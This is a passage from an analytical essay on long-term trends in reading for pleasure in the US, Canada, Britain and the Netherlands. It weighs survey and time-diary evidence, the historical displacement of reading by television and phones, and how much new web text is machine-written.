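The survey puts books, magazines and newspapers in one category, so it can't show how much novel-reading has declined. Newspapers could account for a good part of the overall decline in reading. In the survey results that Infoplease lists, the share of people who had read a newspaper the day before dropped from 49% in 1994 to 42% in 2004, while the share who had read a book rose from 31% to 35%.

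Many newspaper readers have since moved online, and the coding rules may not count what they do there as reading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS 2025 Lexicon*, the list of examples that coders work from, puts web surfing and checking Facebook under computer use. It mentions e-readers such as the Kindle under reading, but not phones or tablets. Someone who tells the interviewer "I read a novel on my phone" will probably count as a reader, while someone who read the same novel but says "I was on my phone" will not.

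Americans averaged about 13 minutes a day of leisure computer use, excluding games, in 2025. If about half of that time were spent on reading that people once did on paper, it would offset the whole seven-minute fall in daily reading since 2004. That is conceivable for news and magazine articles, but much harder to believe for novels.

The survey probably undercounts audiobooks as well, because interviewers record one activity at a time. If a commuter listens to a novel in the car, the interviewer records only the travel. As audiobooks become more popular, this omission makes the decline in reading look worse than it is.

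The Bureau added e-readers to its examples of reading in 2011. In 2021 it added audiobooks to the examples, which already included "books on tape". Both changes should have led coders to count more reading in later years, so they can't explain why the figures fell.

The share of people contacted who took part also fell, from 57.8% to 35.8%, over the period that Bone and colleagues studied. Weighting corrects for differences in age, sex and education, but people who agree to a long phone call may still read more or less than those who refuse. The survey isn't about reading, though, so disliking books is no reason to refuse.

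### A longer series from Canada

Canada's time diaries go back further, and they avoid one of these problems by counting online reading along with print. Prince, Melvin and colleagues (2020), in *Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada*, compared diaries from six years between 1986 and 2015. Over that period, daily reading time fell by about 18 minutes among people aged 50 to 64 and by about 12 minutes among people aged 65 and over. It was flat or fell only slightly among people under 50.

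In 2015, Canadians aged 50 to 64 read for an average of about 18 minutes a day, roughly half as much as three decades earlier. Those aged 65 and over still averaged about 48 minutes, and adults under 50 around 12. As in the United States, the large declines were among older people, and young people had read little to begin with. Because the Canadian figures include online reading, a move from printed newspapers to websites is a less likely explanation there, though some people may have reported such reading as computer time.

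Prince and colleagues also compared the diaries with Canadian health surveys that asked people directly how much they read. The diaries often gave significantly lower figures. The researchers note that Australian diaries also showed small reductions in reading.

### Has AI made a visible difference?

The two most recent American surveys show no new drop. Sparber (2026) reports in *Americans are still in a reading rut* that 16.1% of people read for pleasure on an average day in both 2024 and 2025. Average reading time was about 17 minutes in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *It's Read Across America Day!* (2026), and 16 minutes in 2025. Sparber describes the 2025 figure as seven minutes lower than a decade earlier, but that is the fall since 2004. By Iyengar's figures, the fall since 2015 is only about three minutes.

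If the participation rate had kept falling by 3% a year from 16% in 2023, it would have reached 16% × 0.97², or 15.1%, in 2025. The actual rate was one point higher. To judge whether that means anything, one needs the sampling error, which for a simple random sample is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.161 × 0.839 ÷ 6,100) ≈ 0.47 percentage points

where *p* is the share who read and *n* the number of interviews. This gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. The true margin is wider because the survey interviews extra people about weekends and then gives their answers less weight. If that and the other weighting raise the error by about 30%, which is a guess, the margin becomes 1.2 points and the plausible range runs from 14.9% to 17.3%. The trend's 15.1% falls just inside it.

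Combining the two years gives a slightly more precise test. Fortune's *How Americans spend their time* (2025) puts the 2024 sample at around 7,700 people, which brings the combined sample to about 13,800 and reduces the margin of error to roughly 0.8 points. The old trend predicts an average of 15.3% for the two years, 0.8 points below the actual rate. The decline may therefore have slowed, but the evidence is borderline, especially as the 2023 starting point also has sampling error. The 2025 survey also has a 43-day gap because a government shutdown stopped the interviews in October and early November.

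AI could still have had an effect that these figures don't show, since nobody knows what the rate would have been without it. If the decline was levelling off anyway, AI might have lowered participation by a percentage point unnoticed. A loss of three points within two years would have been hard to miss. The diaries therefore rule out a sudden collapse in reading since ChatGPT, but not a small effect in either direction.

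## What surveys of adults and children show

Recall surveys can show how many people read a novel during the year, which the American time diaries can't. Bone and colleagues warn that the answers are probably biased because many people believe they ought to read. But if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time, repeating the question can still show whether reading is rising or falling.

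### Fewer American adults read books

The Census Bureau has carried out the Survey of Public Participation in the Arts for the National Endowment for the Arts about every five years since 1982. Interviewers ask adults whether they read any books in the past twelve months, not counting books for work or school, and whether they read novels or short stories, poetry, or plays. In 1992, 61% had read a book, according to Bone and colleagues. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Arts Participation Patterns in 2022* (2023) gives more recent figures.

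| Share of US adults who read, in the past year | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any book | 54.6% | 52.7% | 48.5% |
| Novels or short stories | 45.2% | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| Poetry | 6.7% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Plays | 2.9% | 3.7% | 2.4% |

The share of adults who had read any book fell by about six percentage points in the twenty years to 2012 and by another six in the next ten, so the rate of decline roughly doubled. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the latest drop of 4.2 points. In 2022, 6,578 people answered these questions, which gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points before any allowance for weighting. The share of adults who read fiction shrank by a sixth over the decade, compared with a ninth for books of all kinds.

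Audiobooks make up for only part of the decline. Including people who listened to a book raises the 2022 figure from 48.5% to 51.9%, but the 2017 figure counted the same way is 55%, so the share still fell by about three points. Including listeners raises the 2022 figure for fiction more, from 37.6% to 43.2%.

ChatGPT can't have caused any of this decline, because the interviews took place in July 2022, four months before its release. The interviews covered reading over the previous twelve months, so they missed the temporary rise that the time diaries recorded in 2020.

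The Endowment published two reports with opposite messages based on earlier results from the same survey. *Reading at Risk* (2004) reported that the share of adults who read literature (fiction, poetry or plays) had dropped from 56.9% in 1982 to 46.7% in 2002. *Reading on the Rise* (2009) reported a recovery to 50.2% in 2008. The recovery didn't last, and a single increase is weak evidence that a long decline has ended.

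*Reading at Risk* also reported, as The Nation's *Seeing Past the Ivy* points out, that the United States had about 96 million readers of literature in 2002, the same number as in 1982, because the population had grown while the share who read shrank. The Endowment's 2022 figures imply about 93 million readers of novels and short stories alone. Novelists therefore have about as many potential readers today as in 1982, though those readers are a much smaller share of the population.

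Tastes can also change quickly. The share of adults who read poetry rose by three-quarters between 2012 and 2017, then fell by half of that gain. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the share fell from 17.5% in 2017 to 9% in 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Book Reading*.

### Why Pew found no decline

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked Americans a similar question by telephone and got a very different answer. Bone and colleagues report that about 75% had read a book in the previous twelve months, and that this figure hardly changed between 2011 and 2021.

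Much of the gap comes from how the two surveys define reading a book. Pew counted books in any format, including audiobooks, even if people had read only part of them, and it didn't exclude books for work or school. A nurse who read half a training manual and nothing else is a reader in Pew's figures but not in the Endowment's. The Endowment's 2022 survey suggests that audiobooks account for only about three points of the gap, so partly read books and reading for work or school probably matter more.

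The two surveys also differed in who answered them. For 23.2% of the adults in the Endowment's 2022 sample, someone else in the household answered, and that person may not have known about every book the adult had read. The Endowment's response rate was 59.1%, while for most of the decade fewer than one in ten of the people Pew tried to reach by phone took part. People who agree to a poll are probably more interested in public affairs than those who refuse, and the polling company YouGov finds that Americans who follow public affairs closely read more books.

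These differences explain why Pew's figure is higher, but they do not explain as well why it stayed level. Listening to audiobooks may have replaced some reading, which would leave Pew's figure unchanged while the Endowment's fell. Readers may also have made up a larger share of Pew's sample as fewer people agreed to take part. The Endowment's trend is more believable because the time diaries also show a decline. Pew's result still suggests that most Americans open a book during the year, even if fewer of them read one for pleasure.

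### A small minority reads most of the books

In December 2025 YouGov asked 2,203 adult citizens how many books they had read that year. The median was two and the mean was eight. The last column of this table shows each group's share of all the books read, divided by the group's size.

| Books read in 2025 | Share of adults | Share of all books read | Books per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 0 |
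| 1 to 9 | 40% | 18% | about 4 |
| 10 to 49 | 15% | 36% | about 19 |
| 50 or more | 4% | 46% | about 92 |

The number of readers therefore depends mostly on people who read a few books, while the number of books read depends heavily on a small group who read many. If everyone who read between one and nine books stopped reading, the share of adults who read would drop from about 60% to 19%, but the number of books read would fall by only 18%. If the heaviest readers stopped instead, the share would drop by four percentage points and the number of books read would fall by almost half.

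The figure for the heaviest readers is unreliable. Four per cent of 2,203 is only about 88 people, and nearly half the books in the survey are ones they remembered reading. Few people keep an accurate count of that many books, and someone who says "about a hundred" may have read 60. YouGov also draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys, though it weights them to match the population. Reading is clearly very unequal, but the exact shares are uncertain.

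When *Reading at Risk* came out, the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg said that fiction had lost people who used to read a couple of romances or thrillers a year, not admirers of Dostoyevsky. The Nation's reviewer mocked him for claiming to know this, and no survey had followed the same people over time to confirm it. But his guess was reasonable, because time diaries show a rise in reading time per reader, as one would expect if light readers had quit.

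Heavy readers matter especially for a forecast about AI because many of them prefer digital books, the format in which self-publishing authors mostly sell. Only 14% of Americans prefer digital books, but 13% of that group read 50 or more books in 2025, compared with 4% of those who prefer printed books, so roughly two-fifths of the heaviest readers prefer digital. If machine-written novels drove these readers away, total reading could fall sharply while the share of adults who read barely moved. The fall would probably not show up in YouGov's figures for how many people read a book at all, which were similar for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

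### Was mass reading an exception?

In 2005 the sociologists Wendy Griswold, Terry McDonnell and Nathan Wright argued that the era of mass reading, which lasted from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century in north-western Europe and North America, "was the anomaly" (quoted in Konstantinou, 2011, *Alan Jacobs and the Rise of the Reading Class*). They thought reading was returning to "a self-perpetuating minority that we shall call the reading class". Jacobs, a literature professor, also quotes this line, but prefers to divide people into those who love reading and those who don't love it as much, whatever their class.

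Griswold developed the idea of a reading class in *Regionalism and the Reading Class*, which the literary scholars Goldstone and Konstantinou discuss in a published conversation. The reading class is the people who constantly read for entertainment. Griswold puts it at between a quarter and a third of the population in rich countries and around 15% in developing ones. A reading culture is a place where most people routinely read for entertainment and for information beyond what their job or schooling demands. On this account, reading cultures are disappearing but the reading class will persist. This is much milder than Roth's forecast of a "cultic" readership, because it implies that the decline will stop with tens of millions of readers left.

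The historical half of the argument is partly right. According to First Things, the growth of reading in Europe and the Americas in the later nineteenth century was without precedent. Miller's *Serious Reading Was Always a Minority Sport* recounts that when the novelist Anthony Trollope toured the United States in the early 1860s, he found coachmen and labourers reading as well as their employers. Mass reading of books had clearly begun by then, but it is harder to show that it has ended. According to City Journal's *The Classics in the Slums*, a 1940 survey found that 55% of working-class adults in Britain read books. The American figure for adults of all classes in 2022 was similar, at 48.5%, though the surveys covered different countries and probably asked different questions. Konstantinou objects that nobody has comparable data for the nineteenth or early twentieth century, so we can't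 know how exceptional mass reading was.

Mass readers weren't necessarily reading great literature. Miller notes in *Before You Panic About That Atlantic Reading Piece* that *Peyton Place*, a 1956 novel about adultery, incest and murder, sold almost ten million copies in the United States within a decade. People who read mainly for such entertainment could later get it from a screen.

Today's figures fit Griswold's estimate of the size of the reading class only loosely. About 32% of American adults read five or more books in 2025, which is near the top of Griswold's range, but five books a year is too few to count as reading "constantly". Only 19% read ten or more, which is below the range. The figures fit Griswold's account better on education. People with postgraduate degrees read a median of five books, while those with a high school education or less read a median of zero. Griswold also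 held that the reading class was reading more than ever, but the time diaries show that the best-educated Americans read less in 2018 than in 2003.

The theory's most useful prediction is that the decline will level off, which it hadn't done by 2022. The share of adults who read fiction fell from 45.2% in 2012 to 37.6% in 2022, a relative decline of about 1.8% a year. At that rate it would drop below a third in 2029 and reach a quarter around 2044. If the Endowment keeps to its usual timetable, its next survey will be in 2027, when this trend would put the share at about 34%. A result near 38% would suggest that the decline is levelling off, while one near 30% would mean that something had made it worse.

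The theory also doesn't make the loss of a reading culture inevitable. Konstantinou criticises Jacobs for treating the reading public as if it had natural limits, when Griswold and the other sociologists were describing the effects of institutions. Griswold's main example is Norway, where the state bought 1,000 copies of every book a Norwegian author published and gave each member of the authors' union $19,000 a year. Booksellers couldn't compete on price and had to keep books in stock for two years. Norway had one of the highest reading rates in the world. Norwegians are also rich and well educated and might have read a lot without these policies, and Griswold was writing before smartphones spread. Still, the example shows that a country with television and the internet could have a reading culture.

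### American children and teenagers

The largest fall in any of these surveys is among American 17- and 18-year-olds. In the late 1970s, 60% of them told Monitoring the Future, a national survey, that they read a book or magazine every day. By 2016, years before ChatGPT was released, only 16% did, according to Bone and colleagues. The question covers both books and magazines, so the results don't show how much of the decline was in books.

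The federal government also asks younger pupils "How often do you read for fun on your own time?" as part of a test whose questions have stayed largely the same since the 1970s. This table combines figures from the National Center for Education Statistics' *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026) with earlier results from the same test.

| Read for fun almost every day | 1984 | 2012 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024–25 |
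|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 9 | 53% | 53% | 42% | 39% | 37% |
| Age 13 | 35% | 27% | 17% | 14% | 14% |

Daily reading began to decline earlier among 13-year-olds than among nine-year-olds. At 13 it peaked at 37% in 1992, according to Ma and Lurye's *Teens' reading and math scores have stagnated, U.S. test results show* (2026), and has since fallen by 23 points, ten of them by 2012. Nine-year-olds were as likely to read daily in 2012 as in 1984, and their whole decline came after 2012. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Student Experiences* shows that it was steeper for girls. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of nine-year-olds who read almost every day fell from 58% to 42% among girls and from 47% to 37% among boys, which narrowed the gap between them from 11 points to five.

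In the second most recent survey of American 13-year-olds, 14% said they read for fun almost every day. The pupils answered between October and December 2022, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Scores decline again for 13-year-old students in reading and mathematics*, although official publications date the figure to 2023. Almost none of them could have used ChatGPT for more than a few weeks, so the figure is a good baseline. Two years later, in late 2024, it was still 14%. If it had kept falling at the same rate as between 2020 and 2022, it would have been about 12%. The survey might have missed a two-point fall, since probably only around 8,000 pupils answered the question each time and they were clustered in the same schools, but it would probably have caught a fall of four or five points. Among nine-year-olds, the two-point drop between 2022 and early 2025 was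 not statistically significant.

These declines are hard to reconcile with the time diaries, in which 15- to 24-year-olds spent at least as much time reading in 2018 as in 2003. The age groups only partly overlap, and most of the fall among 17- and 18-year-olds may have come before 2003. Teenagers may also have become more honest about how much they read. In 2016, 16% of 17- and 18-year-olds said they read every day, yet only 9.4% of people aged 15 to 24 read anything for pleasure on an average day. If reading has lost some of its prestige at school, fewer pupils will claim to do it, and the surveys will overstate the decline.

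The same test also bears on Marriott's argument that people who read less become worse at reading. Thirteen-year-olds' average reading score in 2025 was not significantly different from the 1971 score, even though far fewer of them now read for fun than in the 1980s. Their scores have fallen since around 2012, which gives his argument some support. Nine-year-olds, however, scored higher in 2025 than in 2022 without reading more for fun. Frequent readers score higher, but this may be because good readers enjoy reading more.

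### Britain's fall after 2022

These surveys show a steep fall after ChatGPT's release only in the United Kingdom. The National Literacy Trust, a charity, surveys pupils there every year, including 125,375 in early 2026. *Children's Reading in 2026* (2026), a summary by ReadingWise, a company that sells reading programmes to schools, includes the charity's results over many years.

| | 2005 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
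|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy reading, ages 8–18 | 51.4% | 58.6% | 47.8% | 43.4% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| Read daily, ages 8–18 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 20.5% | 18.7% | 20.3% |
| Enjoy reading, ages 5–8 | n/a | n/a | 75.4% | 75.3% | 64.7% | 62.6% | 61.6% |

Enjoyment of reading among 8- to 18-year-olds fell by about 1.8 percentage points a year between 2016 and 2022, and by about five points a year over the next three years. The faster decline is the natural place to start looking for harm from AI, because British teenagers began using chatbots in those three years.

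The decline among the youngest children is a reason to doubt that AI was responsible. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of five- to eight-year-olds who enjoyed reading fell by more than ten percentage points, a larger drop than among older pupils. Few children that young would have been using ChatGPT instead of reading, so something else must have affected them, and it may have affected older pupils too.

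The fall recorded in 2024 may even reflect a change in the survey rather than in the children. Daily reading among 8- to 18-year-olds jumped from 32.2% in 2013 to 41.4% in 2014, then fell from 43% to 32% between 2015 and 2016, just as enjoyment was rising. Millions of children are unlikely to have taken up and dropped a daily habit that quickly. A different mix of schools or a change in the questionnaire is more plausible, and either could also have exaggerated the 2024 fall. A very large sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for changes like these.

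Enjoyment and daily reading both rose in 2026, for the first time in several years. The largest increases were among 14- to 18-year-olds, who are surely among the pupils most likely to use AI. If chatbots were putting teenagers off books, their enjoyment should have kept falling. But the 2026 survey ran from January to March, as a government-backed National Year of Reading was starting, and pupils may have answered more enthusiastically because their schools were promoting books. *Reading on the Rise* is a reason not to make too much of one good result.

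The recovery was also mainly among better-off children. Enjoyment rose by 4.3 points among pupils who don't receive free school meals and by only 1.1 points among those who do. The National Literacy Trust's *Our latest research shows modest rise in children's reading engagement* (2026) reports that this more than doubled the gap between the two groups in a year. If the gap kept widening like this for a few more years, Britain would have something closer to Griswold's reading class.

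### Why the young matter for a forecast

Adult surveys react slowly to changes in childhood. Imagine a country with equal numbers of adults at each age from 18 to 77, in which everyone keeps the reading habits they had at 13. Suppose 35% of each older generation read almost daily, but only 14% of each new one does. Every year one of the sixty age groups is replaced, so the share of adults who read almost daily falls by

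(35 − 14) ÷ 60 = 0.35 percentage points a year

After ten years the adult figure has dropped by only 3.5 points, to 31.5%. It keeps falling for another fifty years, even though children's habits stopped changing before it started to fall.

Real American adults are near the beginning of such a process. Someone who was 13 in 2012 is about 27 now, so nearly everyone older than that turned 13 before the steepest part of the decline. Children who were 13 when ChatGPT came out won't turn 18 until 2027. Even if AI has already changed how children read, surveys of adults could hardly show it yet.

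Bone and colleagues cite research finding that regular reading in childhood strongly predicts reading in later life, so parents who read to their children now may influence how much adults read in the 2040s. In Britain, the share of parents who read daily with a child under five fell from 66.1% in 2019 to 45.9% in 2025, according to another National Literacy Trust survey, summarised by Japan's National Diet Library (2026). American time diaries show no such fall, though very few respondents read with children on any given day.

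The YouGov survey gives some reason for optimism about young adults. Those aged 18 to 29 in 2025 were 13 between about 2009 and 2020, when daily reading at that age was falling sharply. Yet 19% of them had read ten or more books in the past year, compared with 17% of people aged 30 to 64. Their average was lower, at 5.8 books, mainly because fewer of them read very large numbers of books. Some may have counted books they read for college courses. But many people who didn't read for fun at 13 may also have started later. If so, the arithmetic above is too pessimistic.

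Americans will wait years for better evidence on this. Anderson notes in *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* that the Department of Education did not fund the test for 17-year-olds in 2025. The department has also cancelled the next round for younger pupils, and NPR's *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (2026) reports that the test won't be given again until 2033, when the 13-year-olds of 2022 will be 24.

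## Did television and phones displace reading?

Television is the best precedent for a new medium that might displace reading, because it reached some places years later than others and researchers could compare people who had it with similar people who didn't. Phones spread almost everywhere at about the same time, which makes their effect much harder to measure.

### Towns that got television late

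In 1973 psychologists at the University of British Columbia learned that a town of 658 people in the east of the province was about to get television. Mountains had blocked the signal, and residents had petitioned for television service, as McMillen recounts in *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, a comic about the study. The town's residents had gone without television because they couldn't receive it, whereas most families elsewhere in Canada without one by then had probably chosen not to have it and may have been keener readers to begin with.

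The researchers, led by Tannis MacBeth Williams, nicknamed the town Notel and surveyed how residents spent their time. They returned in 1975, after Notel had received one channel for two years. In a 1978 thesis from the project, *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour*, Joy explains that the researchers also studied two other small towns in both years. Those towns already had television, so a fall in reading only in Notel would point to television as the cause. Preston, reviewing the resulting book in 1987, called the research excellent.

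People in Notel spent less time reading after television arrived, according to a Government of Canada report. Television also took time from sleep, conversation, knitting, housework, sports and community activities.

*Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) describes a 1959 survey of two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in that town watched for about 100 minutes a day. They spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio than first-graders in the other town, 33 fewer playing, 13 fewer sleeping, and 20 fewer on reading and films combined. These differences add up to 101 minutes, so they account for practically all the viewing.

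Only a fifth of the time that children spent watching television came from reading and films combined. Children could still have lost a large part of their reading time. For example, a child who watched television for 100 minutes a day and cut daily reading from 30 minutes to 15 would have lost half their reading time, but those 15 minutes would account for only 15% of the time spent watching.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also describe a survey of 622 children in Boston in 1950 and 1951, which matched children with and without television by age, sex and social class. Those with television read substantially less. In diaries from twelve countries in 1965, television owners spent about 30% less time on books and magazines than people without a set. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the Notel study, because families who cared little for reading may have been quicker to buy a television.

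### How Dutch reading halved

The Netherlands has the longest record of what happened next. In the mid-1930s, 63% of working people in a national survey regularly read books, according to Bibliopolis' *Reading habits/traces of users*. In 1955–56, 67% of people aged 12 and over read books at least occasionally. The surveys covered different groups and asked about different habits, but they give no sign that reading was declining before television.

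Dutch people spent 22% of their free time reading in 1955, 17% in 1962, 13% in 1975 and 9% in 2000. The share shrank by nearly 4% a year up to 1962, by which time almost half of households had a television, then by about 2% a year until 1975 and 1.5% a year after that. Book reading fell most, from two and a half hours a week in 1955 to just over half an hour in 2000, counting weekday evenings and weekends.

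Knulst and Kraaykamp (1997), in *The Decline of Reading*, used seven national time surveys from 1955 to 1995 to test four explanations for this decline. Competition from television was the clearest cause. The other three, the combination of paid work and housework, a wider choice of leisure activities, and the growing supply of reading matter, each seemed to play some part. This evidence is observational and rests on timing and on differences between groups, but it fits what happened in Notel and covers a whole population over forty years.

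Television reduced reading more among new generations than among existing readers. People born before 1950, who had grown up with print, were the least likely to replace reading with television. Among those born after the war, each five-year birth cohort spent a smaller share of its free time reading than the one before. If AI-generated entertainment affects reading in the same way, the lack of a sudden drop in American reading since ChatGPT's release is weak evidence about the long-term effect.

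Knulst and Kraaykamp reported that by 1995 the remaining readers were largely well-educated people from the pre-war generations. The youngest of them would have been in their late seventies by 2016, yet 72% of Dutch people still read something in a given week that year, according to *Reading:Time* (2018), a study by SCP, the Dutch government's social research institute. As little as ten minutes with a newspaper was enough to count, but reading had clearly continued beyond the pre-war generations.

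### Why some studies found no effect

Several American studies found little or no displacement. *Key Beliefs About TV's Ill Effects Remain Unproven, Study Finds* (Walsh, 1988) reports on a federally funded research review by the psychologists Daniel Anderson and Patricia Collins. They found little evidence that television displaced valuable activities such as reading, and concluded that it had mainly replaced radio, films and comic books. Since comic books are also reading, the disagreement is partly about which kinds of reading count.

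The University of Texas at Austin's *Study supports limiting television time for children* (2006) describes a study in which researchers recorded two full days of activities for 2,900 American children aged 12 and under. Watching television did not interfere with the children's reading.

By then almost every American child had a television, so the Texas researchers could compare only heavy viewers with light ones. If the arrival of television had reduced every child's reading by 15 minutes a day, whether they watched for one hour or four, that comparison would show no effect. Robert Hornik, who reviewed the research in 1981, made a point similar to Walsh's, that the effects of television had become impossible to see once everyone watched it. For that reason, the results from Notel and the Netherlands are better evidence.

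The best evidence suggests that television did not make people worse at reading, which is a separate question from whether they read less. Television reached American cities at different times, partly because the government stopped issuing licences for new stations between 1948 and 1952. Gentzkow and Shapiro used these delays to study the test scores of more than 300,000 pupils in 1965. In a city that got television in 1954, the youngest pupils in the study had grown up with it, while the oldest had lived without it until they were about six. In a city that got it in the 1940s, both groups had grown up with it. If early viewing did harm, the younger pupils should have scored worse relative to the older ones in cities that got television late than in cities that got it early.

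Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that each extra year of television before school raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. They could rule out harm of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Over six years, harm of that size could add up to 0.18, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd, so the study doesn't exclude modest damage. Reading scores, if anything, went up, most of all among children whose mothers had not finished high school or whose families spoke another language at home. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that the effect depends on what a child would otherwise have been doing.

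A correlation between watching television and poor reading can also mislead. *Television, Reading, and Reading Achievement* analysed a three-year panel study and at first found a strong negative link between the two, but the link became weaker and more ambiguous as the statistical methods improved. The history of television is therefore better evidence for the loss of reading time in Marriott's spiral than for the loss of skill.

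### The internet and smartphones

The early internet doesn't seem to have displaced reading as television did. In American time diaries from 2003 to 2007, working-age people who went online in their free time read slightly more that day than those who didn't, perhaps because curious people do more of both. In 1965, by contrast, television owners read less than people without a set.

People blame smartphones more often than television. Shelley (2026) argues in *The global reading crisis that started with smartphones* that children's reading for pleasure was "solid in every report until 2011" and then fell as phones spread. David Shelley runs the publisher Hachette in the United States and Britain, so he has an obvious reason to blame phones before Hachette's books or their prices. He is also promoting a book-industry campaign to get families reading.

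The dates support only part of the claim. Shelley's main figure, a fall from 53% in 2012 to 39% in 2022, is for nine-year-olds, whose reading had been steady until then. Teenagers' reading began to decline long before smartphones, but the decline sped up among 13-year-olds, from half a point per year before 2012 to about one and a quarter points per year between 2012 and 2020. Phones are a plausible reason for the changes at both ages in the 2010s.

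Shelley also writes that reading declined in inverse proportion to the hours people spend on smartphones. Almost anything that fell steadily in the 2010s would show the same pattern, including sales of printed newspapers. Shelley says that a 2025 study of more than 200,000 Americans found a steeper decline among boys and men. This appears to be the time-diary study by Bone and colleagues, which found no large change in the gap between the sexes.

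The decline in reading among Dutch adults doesn't fit Shelley's dates well either. The share who read in a given week fell from 90% in 2006 to 79% in 2011, then more slowly to 72% in 2016. Much of the first drop was in magazine and newspaper reading, and the share of people reading books stopped falling after 2011, when the effect of phones should have begun to show. But SCP found an especially sharp fall among people under 35, as one would expect if digital media were responsible.

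Most of the decline in Americans' reading happened at home, where they had long had other screens, rather than in cafés, parks and waiting rooms, where people can carry a phone but not a television. In the American diaries, the share of readers who read outside the home fell from 9% in 2003 to 6% in 2023. Because the number of readers also dropped, the share of all Americans who read away from home on an average day fell from about 2.5% in the early 2000s to about 1% in 2023. That fall was steep, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the overall decline. These figures probably miss most reading on trains and buses, though.

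Bone and colleagues did not test whether other media displaced reading. A good test would resemble Gentzkow and Shapiro's and compare how much people read for pleasure in places that got fast mobile coverage early and in similar places that got it late. Shelley's argument rests on two trends that happened at the same time. Phones probably contributed to the decline since about 2012, but the evidence that they displaced reading is much weaker than the evidence that television did.

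### Work and school

People also read less when they are busy. SCP found that the more people worked or studied, the less they read in their free time, while housework and caring for others made much less difference. The Dutch people who read the most, averaging 14.5 hours a week, had the most free time, but those who read nothing all week did not have the least free time. Time pressure explained why more men than women read nothing, but not why young people and less educated people so often read nothing.

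Longer working lives may explain only part of the Dutch decline in reading. Women took on much of the extra paid work after the 1950s, and many still did most of the housework, yet Knulst and Kraaykamp found that men's reading fell more steeply. By 1995 women read more than men.

Critics in the Netherlands also blamed schools for teaching too little literature. Verboord and van Rees (2003), in *Do changes in socialization lead to decline in reading level?*, tested this by questioning 562 people who had left secondary school between 1975 and 1998, as well as a parent and a former literature teacher of each person. They scored the authors people read by literary prestige. People whose schools had spent more hours on literature read more prestigious authors as adults, and those who had watched a lot of television when young read less prestigious ones. But changes in schooling, parenting and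 television could not explain the differences between older and younger people. The study also measured what people read, not how much, so it offers little evidence that schools caused the fall in reading time.

### Another pastime or another book

Television could displace reading because it offered an easier way to spend the same evenings. Once a family owned a set, another hour of viewing cost almost nothing and took little effort. A machine-written novel is just as cheap, but reading it still takes effort.

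A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose people divide their free time among activities in proportion to how appealing they find them:

time spent reading ÷ time spent on everything else = appeal of reading ÷ appeal of everything else

For the Netherlands, the left-hand side was 22 ÷ 78, or 0.28, in 1955 and 13 ÷ 87, or 0.15, in 1975. Reading had lost almost half its relative appeal. Television could have caused this without making any book worse, because it raised the appeal of everything else. Extra books don't change the appeal of everything else, so they can reduce reading only by making reading itself less appealing. To match the Dutch decline, they would have to cut its appeal by almost half. If readers can find even a few of the good new books, reading becomes more appealing.

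Anderson and Collins's conclusion about radio, films and comics suggests that a new form of entertainment takes time mainly from whatever it most resembles. A machine-written thriller resembles other thrillers, so it threatens thriller writers more than it threatens the habit of reading.

Some evidence suggests that too much text can put people off. Knulst and Kraaykamp found that the expanding supply of reading matter seemed to have harmed people's appreciation of print "to a certain degree", and Bibliopolis lists an overabundance of free reading matter among the causes of the decline. Free papers and leaflets may have made print seem disposable, and machine-written books could do the same to novels. But oversupply was a minor cause compared with television, and in eighteenth-century Britain reading increased alongside a much larger growth in books.

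AI can also compete with reading for people's time, as television did, even if nobody publishes another machine-written novel. People might spend their evenings talking to a chatbot or watching AI-generated video instead of reading. SCP found that Dutch people who read nothing spent 21% of their media time communicating with others, compared with 10% for the keenest readers. The non-readers were also younger, which may explain much of the difference. Still, if messages from friends can take the place of a book, conversations with a chatbot might too.

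## How much new text is machine-written and who reads it

Machine-written books can change people's reading habits only if people read them. Researchers have estimated how much of the text on the web and in Amazon's e-books is machine-written, and roughly how many readers it attracts.

### Articles on the web

Since early 2025, language models have written about half of new English-language articles on the web, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite, a digital marketing firm, randomly sampled 55,400 articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran three AI-text detectors on each. The AI share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT's release as AI-written.

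Few of the AI-written articles online compete with literature. *More than half of new articles on the internet are being written by AI* (Agniellini, 2026) describes them as mostly news updates, how-to guides, lifestyle posts, reviews and product explainers. Companies publish many of them to attract visitors from search engines without paying a writer.

Readers come across machine-written articles less often than the 50% figure suggests. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. It estimates that models wrote 14% of the articles there, and only 7% of those in first place. The share was 18% among articles that ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity cited in their answers. Graphite didn't measure how many people clicked on the articles.

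Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all web pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. These newer figures cast doubt on Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), which took the levelling-off at 50% as a sign that machine writing may have a limit. If models wrote a constant half of new pages, and new pages replaced old ones at a steady pace, the overall share would rise more and more slowly towards 50%. Because growth sped up instead, AI text is probably spreading through pages that Graphite doesn't count as articles, such as small firms' descriptions of their services.

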